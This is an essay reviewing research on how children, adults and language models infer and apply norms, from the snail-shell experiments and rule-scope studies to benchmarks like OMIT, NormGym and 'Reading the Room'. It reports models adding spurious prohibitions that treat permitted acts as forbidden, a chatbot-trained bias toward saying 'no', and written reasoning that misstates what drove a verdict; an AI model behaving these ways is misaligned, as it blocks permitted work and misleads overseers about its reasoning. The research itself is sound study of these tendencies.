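Some researchers think that people are born ready to look for norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, by Cecilia Heyes, describes an influential version of this view, in which Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that humans genetically inherit two mechanisms. One detects norms and works out their content, and the other stores them and motivates people to obey them and punish violations. Supporters point out that every known culture has norms and that children follow and enforce them early, often without being taught, and they count the protests of three-year-olds as part of the evidence.

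Schmidt and Rakoczy emphasise that children actively look for norms, and suggest that children almost seem to assume that social actions follow norms unless something indicates otherwise. They also find no compelling evidence that other apes understand norms. In one experiment, chimpanzees punished those who stole from them but not those who stole from others. We would expect this difference if humans had inherited a special capacity for norms, but it could also arise because apes grow up without human language or teaching.

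Heyes argues that people inherit only general-purpose learning processes, which other animals share. Through their dealings with other people, children build on these to develop a more specialised ability to think explicitly about norms, which Heyes calls a "cognitive gadget". If this is right, parents and teachers pass on the ability to understand rules as well as the rules themselves.

The three-year-olds' protests fit either view. The children in the snail-shell experiment attended day care in a German city, and adults had probably corrected them thousands of times. From those corrections, they could have formed an overhypothesis that there is usually a right way to do things.

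The way overimitation develops doesn't settle the question either. Keupp and colleagues note that children under two often leave out useless steps that older children copy, and *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012) reports that adults copy such steps more faithfully than preschoolers do. We would expect copying to increase with age if Heyes's account is right, but inherited abilities can also take years to mature.

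A better test would vary children's experience, as Ayars and Nichols did with adults. Researchers could show some children many deliberate actions that people perform in different ways without anyone objecting, then show them a new action and see whether they still correct the puppet. If they corrected it less often than other children, experience would have weakened their expectation of a rule, although an inborn expectation might also weaken in this way. Comparing children from communities that differ widely in how much adults teach and correct them would give more direct evidence of where the expectation comes from.

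## How people and models apply the same rules to hard cases

The children who watched an adult push a snail shell had to work out whether there was a rule at all. Adults often know a rule's exact wording and purpose but still have to decide which cases it covers, because the wording and purpose sometimes conflict. Researchers have given cases like this to both people and language models, so we can compare their answers directly.

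### When the words and the reason conflict

Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing its customers. A diner can break the wording of this rule, defeat its purpose, do both or do neither. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) built six experiments around such cases, with almost 2,500 participants in all.

In one experiment, 359 adults judged cases under eight rules, including bans on dogs, on cars in a park and on shoes in the house. Some had to answer within four seconds, while the others had to wait fifteen seconds and explain their answer in writing. The percentages below are averages over all eight rules, and the dog rule is only an example.

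| Kind of case | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose | Saw a violation within 4 seconds | Saw a violation after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diner brings an unruly dog | yes | yes | 94% | 96% |
| A blind diner brings a well-behaved guide dog | yes | no | 52% | 67% |
| A diner brings a noisy parrot | no | yes | 43% | 26% |
| A diner brings no animal | no | no | 7% | 6% |

The rule's wording mattered more to people than its purpose, even when they were in a hurry. But the purpose changed the rule's scope in both directions. Many people narrowed the rule by excusing cases like the guide dog, and a sizeable minority widened it beyond the meaning of "dogs" by condemning cases like the parrot.

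People given more time followed the rule's wording more often in both kinds of conflict, by 15 percentage points in cases like the guide dog and 17 in cases like the parrot. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people judge the morality of the incident quickly and that reflection then brings them closer to the text. However, the people who waited also saw the rule and the facts again beside the question, and they had to justify their answer. Rereading the rule or justifying an answer might have made them more literal even without the extra time.

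### Good purposes, bad purposes and bad people

If people consult a rule's purpose to find out what the rule-maker meant, it shouldn't matter whether they approve of that purpose. Flanagan and colleagues tested this with 127 students on an introductory law course, who read identically worded rules with either a decent purpose or a bad one. In one story, a king limits speed to 30 km/h, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense.

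Students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether someone had violated a rule. When the person kept to the rule's wording but defeated a decent purpose, the average rating was 3.96. When the purpose was bad, the average was 2.30, not much above the 1.83 for people who violated neither the wording nor the bad purpose. So the students extended a rule beyond its wording to serve its purpose mainly when they thought the purpose was decent.

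Irrelevant facts about a person's character also affected the ratings. In another experiment, some of the 168 students read about a blind diner who treated his guide dog cruelly by carrying it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation, which has no bearing on whether the dog disturbs other diners. Across four rules, people who broke only a rule's wording received an average rating of 4.37 when they had behaved badly in some such way and 2.60 when they had not.

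Some of this difference may have arisen because participants who could only say whether someone broke the rule used that answer to express disapproval. When a further experiment let 213 adults condemn the person separately, the gap in such cases shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.7. The comparison is rough because the participants and rating scales also differed, but it suggests that moral disapproval has less effect on how people read a rule than the students' answers implied.

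A rule's purpose also counts for more when it is easy to guess. If a flat's owner bans shoes, most people would guess that she wants clean floors, and fewer that she wants less noise. Flanagan and colleagues told 404 adults one purpose or the other. Defeating an easily guessed purpose raised ratings by 1.52 points on a four-point scale, while defeating an obscure one raised them by 0.82. Whether the person in the story knew the purpose made no difference.

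This supports the fifth prediction, that stated reasons help to settle a rule's scope, but participants gave most weight to the reasons they could have supplied themselves. Those are the reasons a rule-maker least needs to state. If participants had taken every stated reason at face value, they would have given the two purposes equal weight.

### Exceptions the other person would accept

People can think an act breaks a rule but is still the right thing to do. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, studied such cases with a deliberately odd story. A rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. Under an ordinary rule, only owners may alter their property, and Hank can't reach an agreement with the neighbour first.

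The researchers suggest that people decide by "virtual bargaining", which means imagining whether the two neighbours would reach a deal if they talked it over. If Hank could pay to have the house repainted and both men would still be much better off, he may go ahead, provided he shares the money.

In the first study, 360 adults considered ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing a house. Each participant saw one offer, either a payment between $100 and $1 million or a threat to kill Hank's son if Hank refused. More people approved when the payment was larger and when the damage was smaller. But about 60% rejected every case they saw, as if the property rule had no exceptions.

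The people who approved seem to have treated the payment as a way to get the consent of the person the rule protects. If they had just added up the gains and losses, they would have wanted Hank to give the money to whoever would benefit most from it. Levine and colleagues tested this by telling another group about two strangers. Hank could take $1 million to paint Steve's house, while somebody else had painted Carol's house by mistake. Of 163 participants, 42% said Hank should accept and pay Steve alone, about 10% said he should pay both, and 2% said he should give the money to charity. Nobody chose paying Carol alone, and almost all the others said he should refuse. Most people therefore thought Hank owed Carol nothing, even though she had suffered the same thing as Steve.

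Two more studies described the neighbour either as reasonable and likely to agree, or as so protective of his house that he would refuse even a deal that left him better off. The first had only 145 participants and was inconclusive. The second had 582, and people were clearly more willing to have Hank paint the house and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable.

People can evidently work out an exception they have never seen anyone make, by thinking about whom the rule protects and what that person would accept. But the participants may not have been judging the rule's scope. A participant who approved of the blue paint may have thought that the property rule doesn't cover changes the owner would welcome, or that it does cover them but Hank had good reason to break it. Participants were asked whether Hank's act was morally acceptable, and someone with either view would say yes.

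The strict participants' answers are ambiguous too. They may have cared only about the rule, or they may have imagined that the neighbour would be furious. Levine and colleagues propose telling these participants that the neighbour would be happy with compensation. Only those who had imagined his anger should then change their minds.

### Language models on the same cases

Earlier studies found that models' judgments of rule violations closely match people's, but those studies used cases already published online, which the models may have memorised. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) therefore wrote new versions of the cases for four rules. For the dog rule, for instance, they replaced a naughty monkey with a squawking parrot. They gave either the old or the new versions to 115 people and four models, running each model 240 times.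 The most recent model had a training cut-off in May 2024, before the new cases existed.

Wording and purpose both affected every model's answers in both old and new cases. Breaking the wording raised people's ratings by 3.1 points on a seven-point scale for the old cases and 2.8 for the new ones. It raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points for the old cases and 2.6 to 3.5 for the new ones.

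The researchers had tried to match the two sets of cases exactly, so they did not expect the wording to matter less in the new ones. They take this shift, which appeared in both people and models, as a sign that models respond to subtle features of a case much as people do. The result is suggestive, but the human shift was small and only just significant, so the match may be partly luck.

The new cases were also very similar to the old ones, so a model that had memorised the verdict on the monkey could reach the same verdict on the parrot with little understanding. One of the four rules banned vehicles from a park, an example lawyers have argued about since Hart. The results make it unlikely that the models were repeating memorised answers, but they don't show how the models would handle a rule unlike any in their training.

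Models' moral answers may also depend on trivial features of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments do not hold up. Nunes and colleagues checked for this in four newer and smaller models by varying the instructions and reversing the rating scale. The models' average ratings still correlated with people's at 0.78 or more in every version, and typically at about 0.91. Judgments about wording and purpose seem less sensitive to such changes than the choices Oh and Demberg examined.

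### Agreement on average, but less disagreement

Those correlations compare averages, so they can hide a difference in spread. People's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points. Across repeated runs, the figure was about 0.7 for Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, and just under 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Nunes and colleagues had already adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, to match people's spread as closely as they could.

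A model may therefore give nearly the same answer every time to a case on which people disagree. If half the people who read a rule think it covers guide dogs, the rule is unclear and its author should probably rewrite it. Someone who tested the wording on only one model might never discover that it was unclear.

Two other experiments told models that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for fifteen. Each answer was essentially one number, so the instruction couldn't change how long a model worked on it. The instruction didn't affect the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but it did affect Gemini Pro's. When only the rule's wording was broken, Gemini Pro judged 54% of cases to be violations with the four-second message and 70% with the fifteen-second one, close to the 52% and 67% for people who were really under those conditions. When only the rule's purpose was defeated,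 Gemini Pro's rate hardly changed between the two messages, whereas people's fell from 43% with four seconds to 26% with fifteen.

The messages changed the answers of all four newer models, two in the same direction as people and two partly in the opposite direction. These effects depended heavily on the wording of the researchers' instructions. Still, a model that answers differently when someone mentions a time limit may be predicting what a hurried person would say, so a model can match people's verdicts about a rule without reaching them the same way.

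Nunes and colleagues gave models something closer to real thinking time by varying reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. They tested five models released by early July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and more effort made no detectable difference for three of them. For Claude Sonnet 5, breaking a rule's wording raised the share of "violation" answers by 79 percentage points at low effort and by 69 at high effort. GPT-OSS, an openly available model, also relied somewhat less on the wording at higher effort. People who had to wait before answering, by contrast, became more literal.

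The researchers also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. In most of it, the models argued from the rule's wording, even in cases where only its purpose was at issue, and they seldom mentioned the purpose. Yet the purpose clearly affected their verdicts. This is a reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning to find out how broadly it interprets a rule.

In all these experiments, the models received the rule and its purpose in words. The results are good evidence that a model can use a stated reason to narrow or widen a rule, as the fifth prediction requires. But Nunes and colleagues never left the purpose out, so we can't tell how much the stated reason added to what the models would have guessed without it.

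### Saying no twice

People and models may interpret a rule by its words or its purpose, but they may also prefer to leave things alone. Ordinary moral dilemmas make this preference hard to detect. In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains that the option that saves more people also requires action, so a person who declines to pull the lever may be following a rule against killing or may just dislike intervening.

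The same difficulty affects comparisons of models. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 42% of 1,000 attempts, and o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in 99%. When the only way to save the group was to push a man off a bridge, GPT-4o advised pushing him in 0% of attempts and o1-mini in 40%. The reasoning model may have given more weight to the number of lives, or it may have had a stronger bias toward action.

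Researchers can separate these explanations by asking about the same choice twice and changing only what happens if the person choosing does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer, and whose friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects.

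| Have your friend kill the deer? | Stop your friend from killing the deer? | What the two answers have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer dies quickly |
| No | Yes | The deer lives on in pain |
| No | No | The driver does nothing |
| Yes | Yes | The driver intervenes |

Someone who answers "no" twice lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so the deer's fate depends entirely on what would have happened anyway. These researchers measure omission bias by this pattern of answers.

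Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models have a stronger omission bias than people. They first compared models with a representative sample of 285 American adults. They then repeated the finding in two further studies with 474 and 491 people, the second of which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

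Most of the models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* has a simple example. You are on an important call when your roommate runs into serious trouble. One version of the question is whether you would leave the call to help, and the other is whether you would stay on it rather than help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because it means staying on the call in the first version and leaving it in the second, so a preference for inaction can't explain it.

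Cheung and colleagues compared models with different training to investigate where the biases come from. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version of Llama 3.1 tuned for use as a chatbot showed the bias, but the version with only pretraining did not. Neither did Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. So the bias probably came from training for chatbot use, not from pretraining text or from fine-tuning in general.

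However, one family of models is weak evidence for a general claim, and the comparison doesn't show whether the bias came from supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might make it say "no" more often in general, but none of these studies tested this by varying the number of refusals in training.

### Larger models and harder dilemmas

Lee and colleagues point out that Cheung and colleagues had only 13 pairs of dilemmas, whereas their own benchmark, OMIT, has 218. They started from 680 difficult scenarios and had a language model rewrite each as a pair like the one about the deer. Another model then answered every usable pair five times, each time reasoning from a different ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of duty. The researchers kept a pair only if at least one theory consistently favoured each outcome.

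Eight models then answered without such instructions. They chose inaction in both versions 6% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. In the three families with two models each, the larger model did so less often.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55% (12 billion weights) | 30% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% (8 billion) | 11% (70 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27% (9 billion) | 17% (27 billion) |

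Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the larger models may have been trained differently. Lee and colleagues separately tested five more models, whose scores ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the much older Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, which suggests that the bias doesn't simply disappear as models improve. None of the thirteen models was among the strongest of 2026, so the results don't show how much of the bias those models have.

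The researchers' choice of pairs raises the rates. The eight models averaged 30% on the benchmark's pairs, 17% on a random sample of all usable pairs, and 12% on a sample of those left out. The bias seems to appear mostly when the choice is hard. OMIT has no human participants, so it can't confirm that models are more biased than people.

A low rate of inaction doesn't guarantee consistency, either. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of the original eight models, at 6%, but it intervened in both versions 23% of the time, more than any other model. GPT-4o, which Cheung and colleagues had also tested, intervened twice in 9% of pairs and did nothing twice in 6%, so it did not lean towards inaction on these dilemmas.

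In OMIT, as in the deer example, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would appear to prefer inaction. Cheung and colleagues found this tendency in most of their models, so some of the bias in OMIT may be a bias towards the word "no". Half of the pairs could have used the question "Will you let your friend go ahead?", so that doing nothing meant answering "yes".

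Changing the prompt changed the rates a great deal. Asking the models to think step by step cut the average from 30% to 14%, and asking them to state a general moral principle before answering cut it to 21%. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the average to 40%. Asking them to imagine the situation with the default reversed, which is close to explaining the test to them, raised it to 57%.

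Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which commits early to doing nothing then justifies that answer. This explanation fits the averages better than it fits some individual models. Stating a principle first raised the rate for the smaller Llama model from 49% to 90%. The two helpful prompts also roughly doubled the average rate of intervening in both versions, from 6% to 14% with one prompt and 11% with the other, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

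### Why a preference for inaction is not an act-based rule

The paired questions don't show that models read rules as act-based. An act-based rule against killing animals forbids the driver to have the deer killed, but it allows her to stop her friend or let him go ahead. A preference for inaction concerns which permitted option she chooses, and she could have it even where no rule applies.

Someone can also answer "no" twice because of an act-based rule, without any general preference for inaction. Suppose the driver believes she must never have an animal killed, but also that this deer would be better off dead. She won't give the instruction, because it would break her rule. She won't stop her friend either, because she is glad of the result. The scoring would count her as biased, although her rule and her view about the deer explain both answers.

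Asking what is permissible, as well as what the driver should do, would help to distinguish an act-based rule from a preference for doing nothing. If she holds the act-based rule, she should say that stopping her friend is permissible but giving the instruction is not. If she merely prefers to do nothing, she may say that both are permissible and still do neither.

If a model had inferred act-based rules from examples, learning several outcome-based rules should change how it interprets a new rule, as it did for the adults in Ayars and Nichols's experiments. A general reluctance to act might not change in this way. Cheung and colleagues and Lee and colleagues gave their models dilemmas, and Nunes and colleagues gave theirs rules already stated in words. None of them had a model infer a rule from a violation, so their results don't show whether models share people's tendency to infer act-based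 rules.

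## How models infer rules from examples in their input

In the comparisons above, researchers stated each rule to the models. But a user may paste in examples instead, or use a model among people who never wrote their rules down. The model then has to infer the rule from its input. Researchers can test this kind of in-context learning much as they test people, by giving a few examples and asking about new cases.

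### Powers of two and even numbers

In the simplest test, the number game described earlier, a hidden program produces numbers up to 100. If it produces 2, 16 and 4, a learner should expect 32 and doubt 12, because three random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models on sets of one to four numbers from an earlier study of 606 people. For each set, the models answered yes or no to whether the program that produced it would also produce other numbers. The researchers checked which of 33 candidate rules, such as "even" or "ends in 3", best matched each model's answers. If a model follows the size principle, its answers should more closely match the rule that fits the examples and covers the fewest numbers as the examples accumulate.

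People's answers showed this pattern clearly. When the researchers simply asked the models, most didn't show it, and GPT-4o showed it only slightly, with three or four numbers. Ignorance of arithmetic can't explain GPT-4o's result, because it identified even numbers, primes and multiples of seven almost perfectly.

The researchers also tried two prompts that drew attention to possible rules. One contained two worked examples, each giving a yes-or-no answer and then the rule behind it. The other listed the properties of every number involved, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

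| | Simply asked | Two worked examples | Properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| People | 24% | | |

When the properties were listed, GPT-4o favoured the smallest rule about as strongly as people did. The other models improved less consistently, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern. Similar tests with cities instead of numbers, with rules like "in Europe" or "a capital", also gave mixed results.

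Listing the properties may make the game too easy, though, because a model could use the shortcut of accepting only numbers that have every property the examples share. After 2, 16 and 4, the shared properties are "even" and "power of two", so the model would reject 12 without considering how many even numbers there are. The shortcut would look more like the size principle as examples accumulate, because each new example can remove properties from the shared list. So the experiment shows that some models can use candidate rules listed in their input, but not that they weigh those rules by size.

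This matters for the second prediction, that compliant examples yield broad prohibitions. If we treat the program's outputs as its permitted actions, the smallest rule forbids the most. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers when simply asked, as if almost nothing were forbidden, while GPT-3.5 accepted only 4%. Neither model's answers followed the examples in the way the theory describes.

Newer models can go wrong by settling on one rule too quickly. *CogGym* (2026) describes a game in which a program had produced 15, 39 and 35. Only 2 of 11 people thought it was likely to produce 41, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered that 41 was likely in all ten of their runs, because it is odd like the others.

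Here the size principle supports people's caution. The range from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers, half as many as there are odd numbers up to 100, so the three examples favour that range over "odd" by 8 to 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not include ranges among their candidate rules, but the Bayesian model in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) does. *CogGym* chose this game because people and models disagreed so sharply on it, which means the game illustrates one way models can fail but not how common that failure is.

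### Rules about shapes and colours

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave models a harder task that other researchers had already given to people. The learner sees a few objects at a time (one might be a medium blue rectangle), has to work out which ones are "wudsy", and then sees the right answers. Of the 112 hidden rules, 34 combined features using words like "and", "or" and "not". Under the other 78, whether an object was wudsy depended on the other objects in the set, as in "same colour as another object".

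The table gives the accuracy of people and two of the best models on the last quarter of the objects.

| | Rules that combine features | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 97% | 78% |

These models sorted objects about as well as people. In a second experiment, GPT-4 also had to state the rule it was using. Its labels agreed with its stated rule about 96% of the time, which suggests that the statements described its behaviour fairly accurately. Yet its final statement was equivalent to the true rule for only 44.1% of the rules that combined features and none of those that compared objects. The corresponding figures for a Bayesian model were 82.4% and 22.7%.

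Many of the wrong statements were close to the correct rule. Under one rule, every object was wudsy except circles that weren't blue. GPT-4 stated this rule as "rectangle or triangle", which fits 93% of the examples but leaves out blue circles. If "wudsy" had meant "forbidden", GPT-4's prohibition would have been roughly right but too narrow.

GPT-4 often built its rules by listing the features of wudsy objects it had already seen. Such a rule can easily be too narrow, but this isn't evidence for the size principle, because the experimenters generated objects at random and then labelled them. With examples produced that way, a Bayesian learner would have had no reason to prefer narrow rules.

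Loo and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers, after which it explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects, more than the best Bayesian model did. When they fine-tuned it on the correct answers instead, it reached 93% accuracy but explained only 57.6% of the variation. A model can therefore learn these rules well without learning them as people do. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) reports that networks predicted human judgments better than all 21 earlier Bayesian models when they were trained first on a Bayesian model's answers and then on people's answers.

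Other work suggests that models have more trouble thinking of the right rule than applying it. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a model to find a rule. A method that searched through explicit hypotheses did about as well as people, while one that wrote a program directly from the examples did notably worse. Even with the better method, difficulty generating good hypotheses still limited performance.

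*MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on altered arithmetic, and most did better when given only a statement of the new rule than when given only 512 examples. These models had failed to infer the rule from the examples, rather than dismissing them as noise. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 87.7% from the examples alone and 83.7% from the statement alone. In the text games of *Hero's Journey* (2026), models that stated the hidden rules better also played more efficiently, though the correlation was weaker than in people (0.54 versus 0.85).

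### A newcomer in a café

These rules only described which numbers or objects belonged together, so nobody could break them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested norms of conduct. Each model controlled a newcomer in a simulated café, a grid of squares shared with up to nine other agents that followed simple scripts. The newcomer had two errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and the café had a hidden norm, such as "no one may leave through the bottom door" or "at most one agent may be in this zone". An agent could break the norm, but a red X then appeared on the agent for one step, visible to everyone.

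The researchers wrote 50 such norms and made them arbitrary so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling how people behave in real cafés. The newcomer spent 200 steps moving about, watching the others and updating a written statement of what it thought the norm was. One of the other agents always ignored the norm, so there were violations to learn from.

The model then used its final statement in new episodes, some in the same café and others in unfamiliar layouts, such as a bank or a library. In every episode, the shortest route broke the norm. Li and colleagues counted a joint success when the newcomer finished both errands without violating the norm.

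| Newcomer | Joint success, familiar layout | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Li and colleagues based the human figure on the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but a typical person might do no better than Claude Opus 5.

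GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm, not following it. What the models did learn carried over fairly well to new places. By contrast, the better of two reinforcement-learning networks practised each norm for a million steps, but its score fell from 12.7% in the café to 2.0% elsewhere. The language models seem to have learned something closer to a general rule, while the network seems to have learned something closer to a particular path through the café.

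Claude Opus 5 did best on norms about where anyone may go (69% in the café) and worst on norms about sharing doors, seats and zones (30%). People also did worst on the sharing norms, at 67%. Most of these norms depended on an agent's social group, shown by the colour of its shirt. But they also covered crowding and the order for filling seats, so the low scores don't show that models mistake a rule about one group for a rule about everyone.

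### Learning from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues tracked how accurately each model stated the norm. Accuracy improved most after the newcomer itself got a red X, less after another agent got one, and hardly at all after others complied. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although the newcomer kept breaking norms afterward. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

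The theory doesn't explain this asymmetry. A red X marks a violation whoever gets it, so a Bayesian learner should learn about as much from it either way. Compliance is often weak evidence that a prohibition exists, as in the earlier case with a thousand possible acts. But it can rule out a prohibition that is too broad, because one unpunished act shows that the norm allows that act.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to use this evidence in one episode. By step 40, it had inferred that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without getting a red X, but the model kept its rule until the newcomer got a red X for one of its own moves.

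The way the models received the evidence may explain part of this. According to Li and colleagues, the prompts stated in words when the newcomer had received a sanction, and the model's memory recorded this, while other agents' sanctions appeared as marks in the picture. The memory held only the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps with sanctions, so most of the 173 harmless moves soon dropped out of it. Even so, the last ten steps would have contained about thirty harmless moves on average, which should have been plenty. Presenting every sanction in the same form would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

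The models also inferred rules that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules in its final statement, and 43% of its rules were spurious additions to the norm. In one café, it correctly inferred that the queue bent to the left, but added that agents must leave by a particular route and keep clear of the doorways and a display. The model overgeneralized by treating permitted acts as forbidden.

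The scoring gave the newcomer a good reason to be cautious. It lost 20 points for a violation, as many as both errands earned, but only 0.1 for an extra step, so it could walk around a zone it was unsure about while losing almost nothing. The reinforcement-learning networks became far more cautious than this. They finished nearly all their errands in the café when there were no penalties, but with penalties their scores for finishing errands fell to between 11% and 16%, and they did nothing but wait in about a fifth of episodes.

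Li and colleagues then tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms. They fine-tuned it on 33 of the norms and tested it on 17 others of the same kinds. Training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm worked best, raising joint success from 0% to 13.7%. Training on judgments alone raised its accuracy at judging moves from 53% to 80% but left joint success at 0%. None of the training made the model revise its statement much after watching others.

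This is only weak support for the fourth prediction, that earlier rules shift expectations about new ones. After training on up to 11 norms of the same kind, a learner that formed overhypotheses should have had a good idea of what the next norm might look like. But the gains were modest, and part of them may have come from the model getting better at the errands. A larger model might also have learned more from the same training.

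### A debate with an unspoken entry rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used a norm to control who could join a conversation. Three models discussed difficult exam questions over several rounds. Two of them knew the norm and followed it, and the third was a newcomer. If the newcomer's message broke the norm, the other two replied only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning. The study used 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a smiley, writing exactly three paragraphs, or using the invented word "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the 50 questions went on.

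A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model than newcomers usually ran on. But its instructions didn't mention any norm, and told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage. A person who got no reply might also become friendlier before trying a musical note.

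Wynn and colleagues then added what they call normative modules. Each one prompts a model, either the newcomer or another, to rewrite the newcomer's message before it goes out.

| Module | How it works | What its instructions ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message using past transcripts | Consistency with the patterns in the transcripts |
| Infer + Edit | States the norm, then rewrites the message | A short summary of the criteria that agents must meet |
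| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones, then rewrites | The minimal rule that explains the difference |
| Theory of Mind | Also estimates what each member believes the norm is | The minimal rule, which concerns surface features such as symbols |

The modules helped a great deal, but unevenly. On average, messages followed the norm 69% of the time when Gemma 4 31B powered the module, and about 35% of the time with Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the most reliable module, at 61%. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a norm of beginning messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed an otherwise identical norm using "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

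Part of the benefit probably came from the instructions. Three of the modules told the model that the community had a norm or criteria to find, and the Theory of Mind module also described what kind of norm to expect. Models similarly did better in the number game once the prompt pointed them towards possible rules.

Messages also satisfied norms that required a word at least a certain number of times more often (42%) than norms that required an exact number (17%). A newcomer that uses "true" five times when the norm requires exactly two may have inferred too loose a rule, or it may have inferred the right rule and miscounted.

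### Copying habits along with the norm

In a further experiment, the members also had habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but members also often used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module identified the norm but classed the three habits as required in every message too.

Modules that followed the norm better generally also copied the habits more often, and some copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The two modules that compared members' messages with the newcomer's copied the habits somewhat less.

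The models saw compliant examples and inferred a demanding rule, which seems to support the second prediction. But a learner that used all the evidence would have ruled out many of the habits as requirements. If one member always writes "velmish" and the other doesn't, and both remain in the conversation, then the norm can't require it. Copying everything is also a sensible way to get in when extra symbols aren't penalized, and a newcomer who gets in that way has little reason to find out which symbol mattered.

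Direct Edit's copying is even weaker evidence of how models infer norms, because the model was instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts, and adding a star and "velmish" did that. Contrastive and Theory of Mind are a fairer test, since in those the model was asked for the minimal rule.

To make copying hurt performance, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told the newcomer and the modules about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following then fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the models kept copying even when it hurt their performance. This inference is plausible but indirect, because a model that ignored the sonnets might still have done worse if the sonnets made the real norm harder to spot.

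Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who copy useless steps because they take them for norms and copy less when copying has a downside. The contrast is too simple, because children are selective in only some experiments. In the study by Lyons and colleagues, they kept copying after an adult told them to leave out anything silly. *Reading the Room* also did not test children, and its task has little in common with the children's task of getting a toy out of a box.

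The newcomer was a small model too, Gemma-3 with 4 billion weights, although larger models made the inferences in some modules. Small models may be especially prone to copying. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that models with 0.14 to 1.7 billion weights tended to repeat an action they had just seen fail, largely because they copied text from their input. In one family of models, the larger ones copied less.

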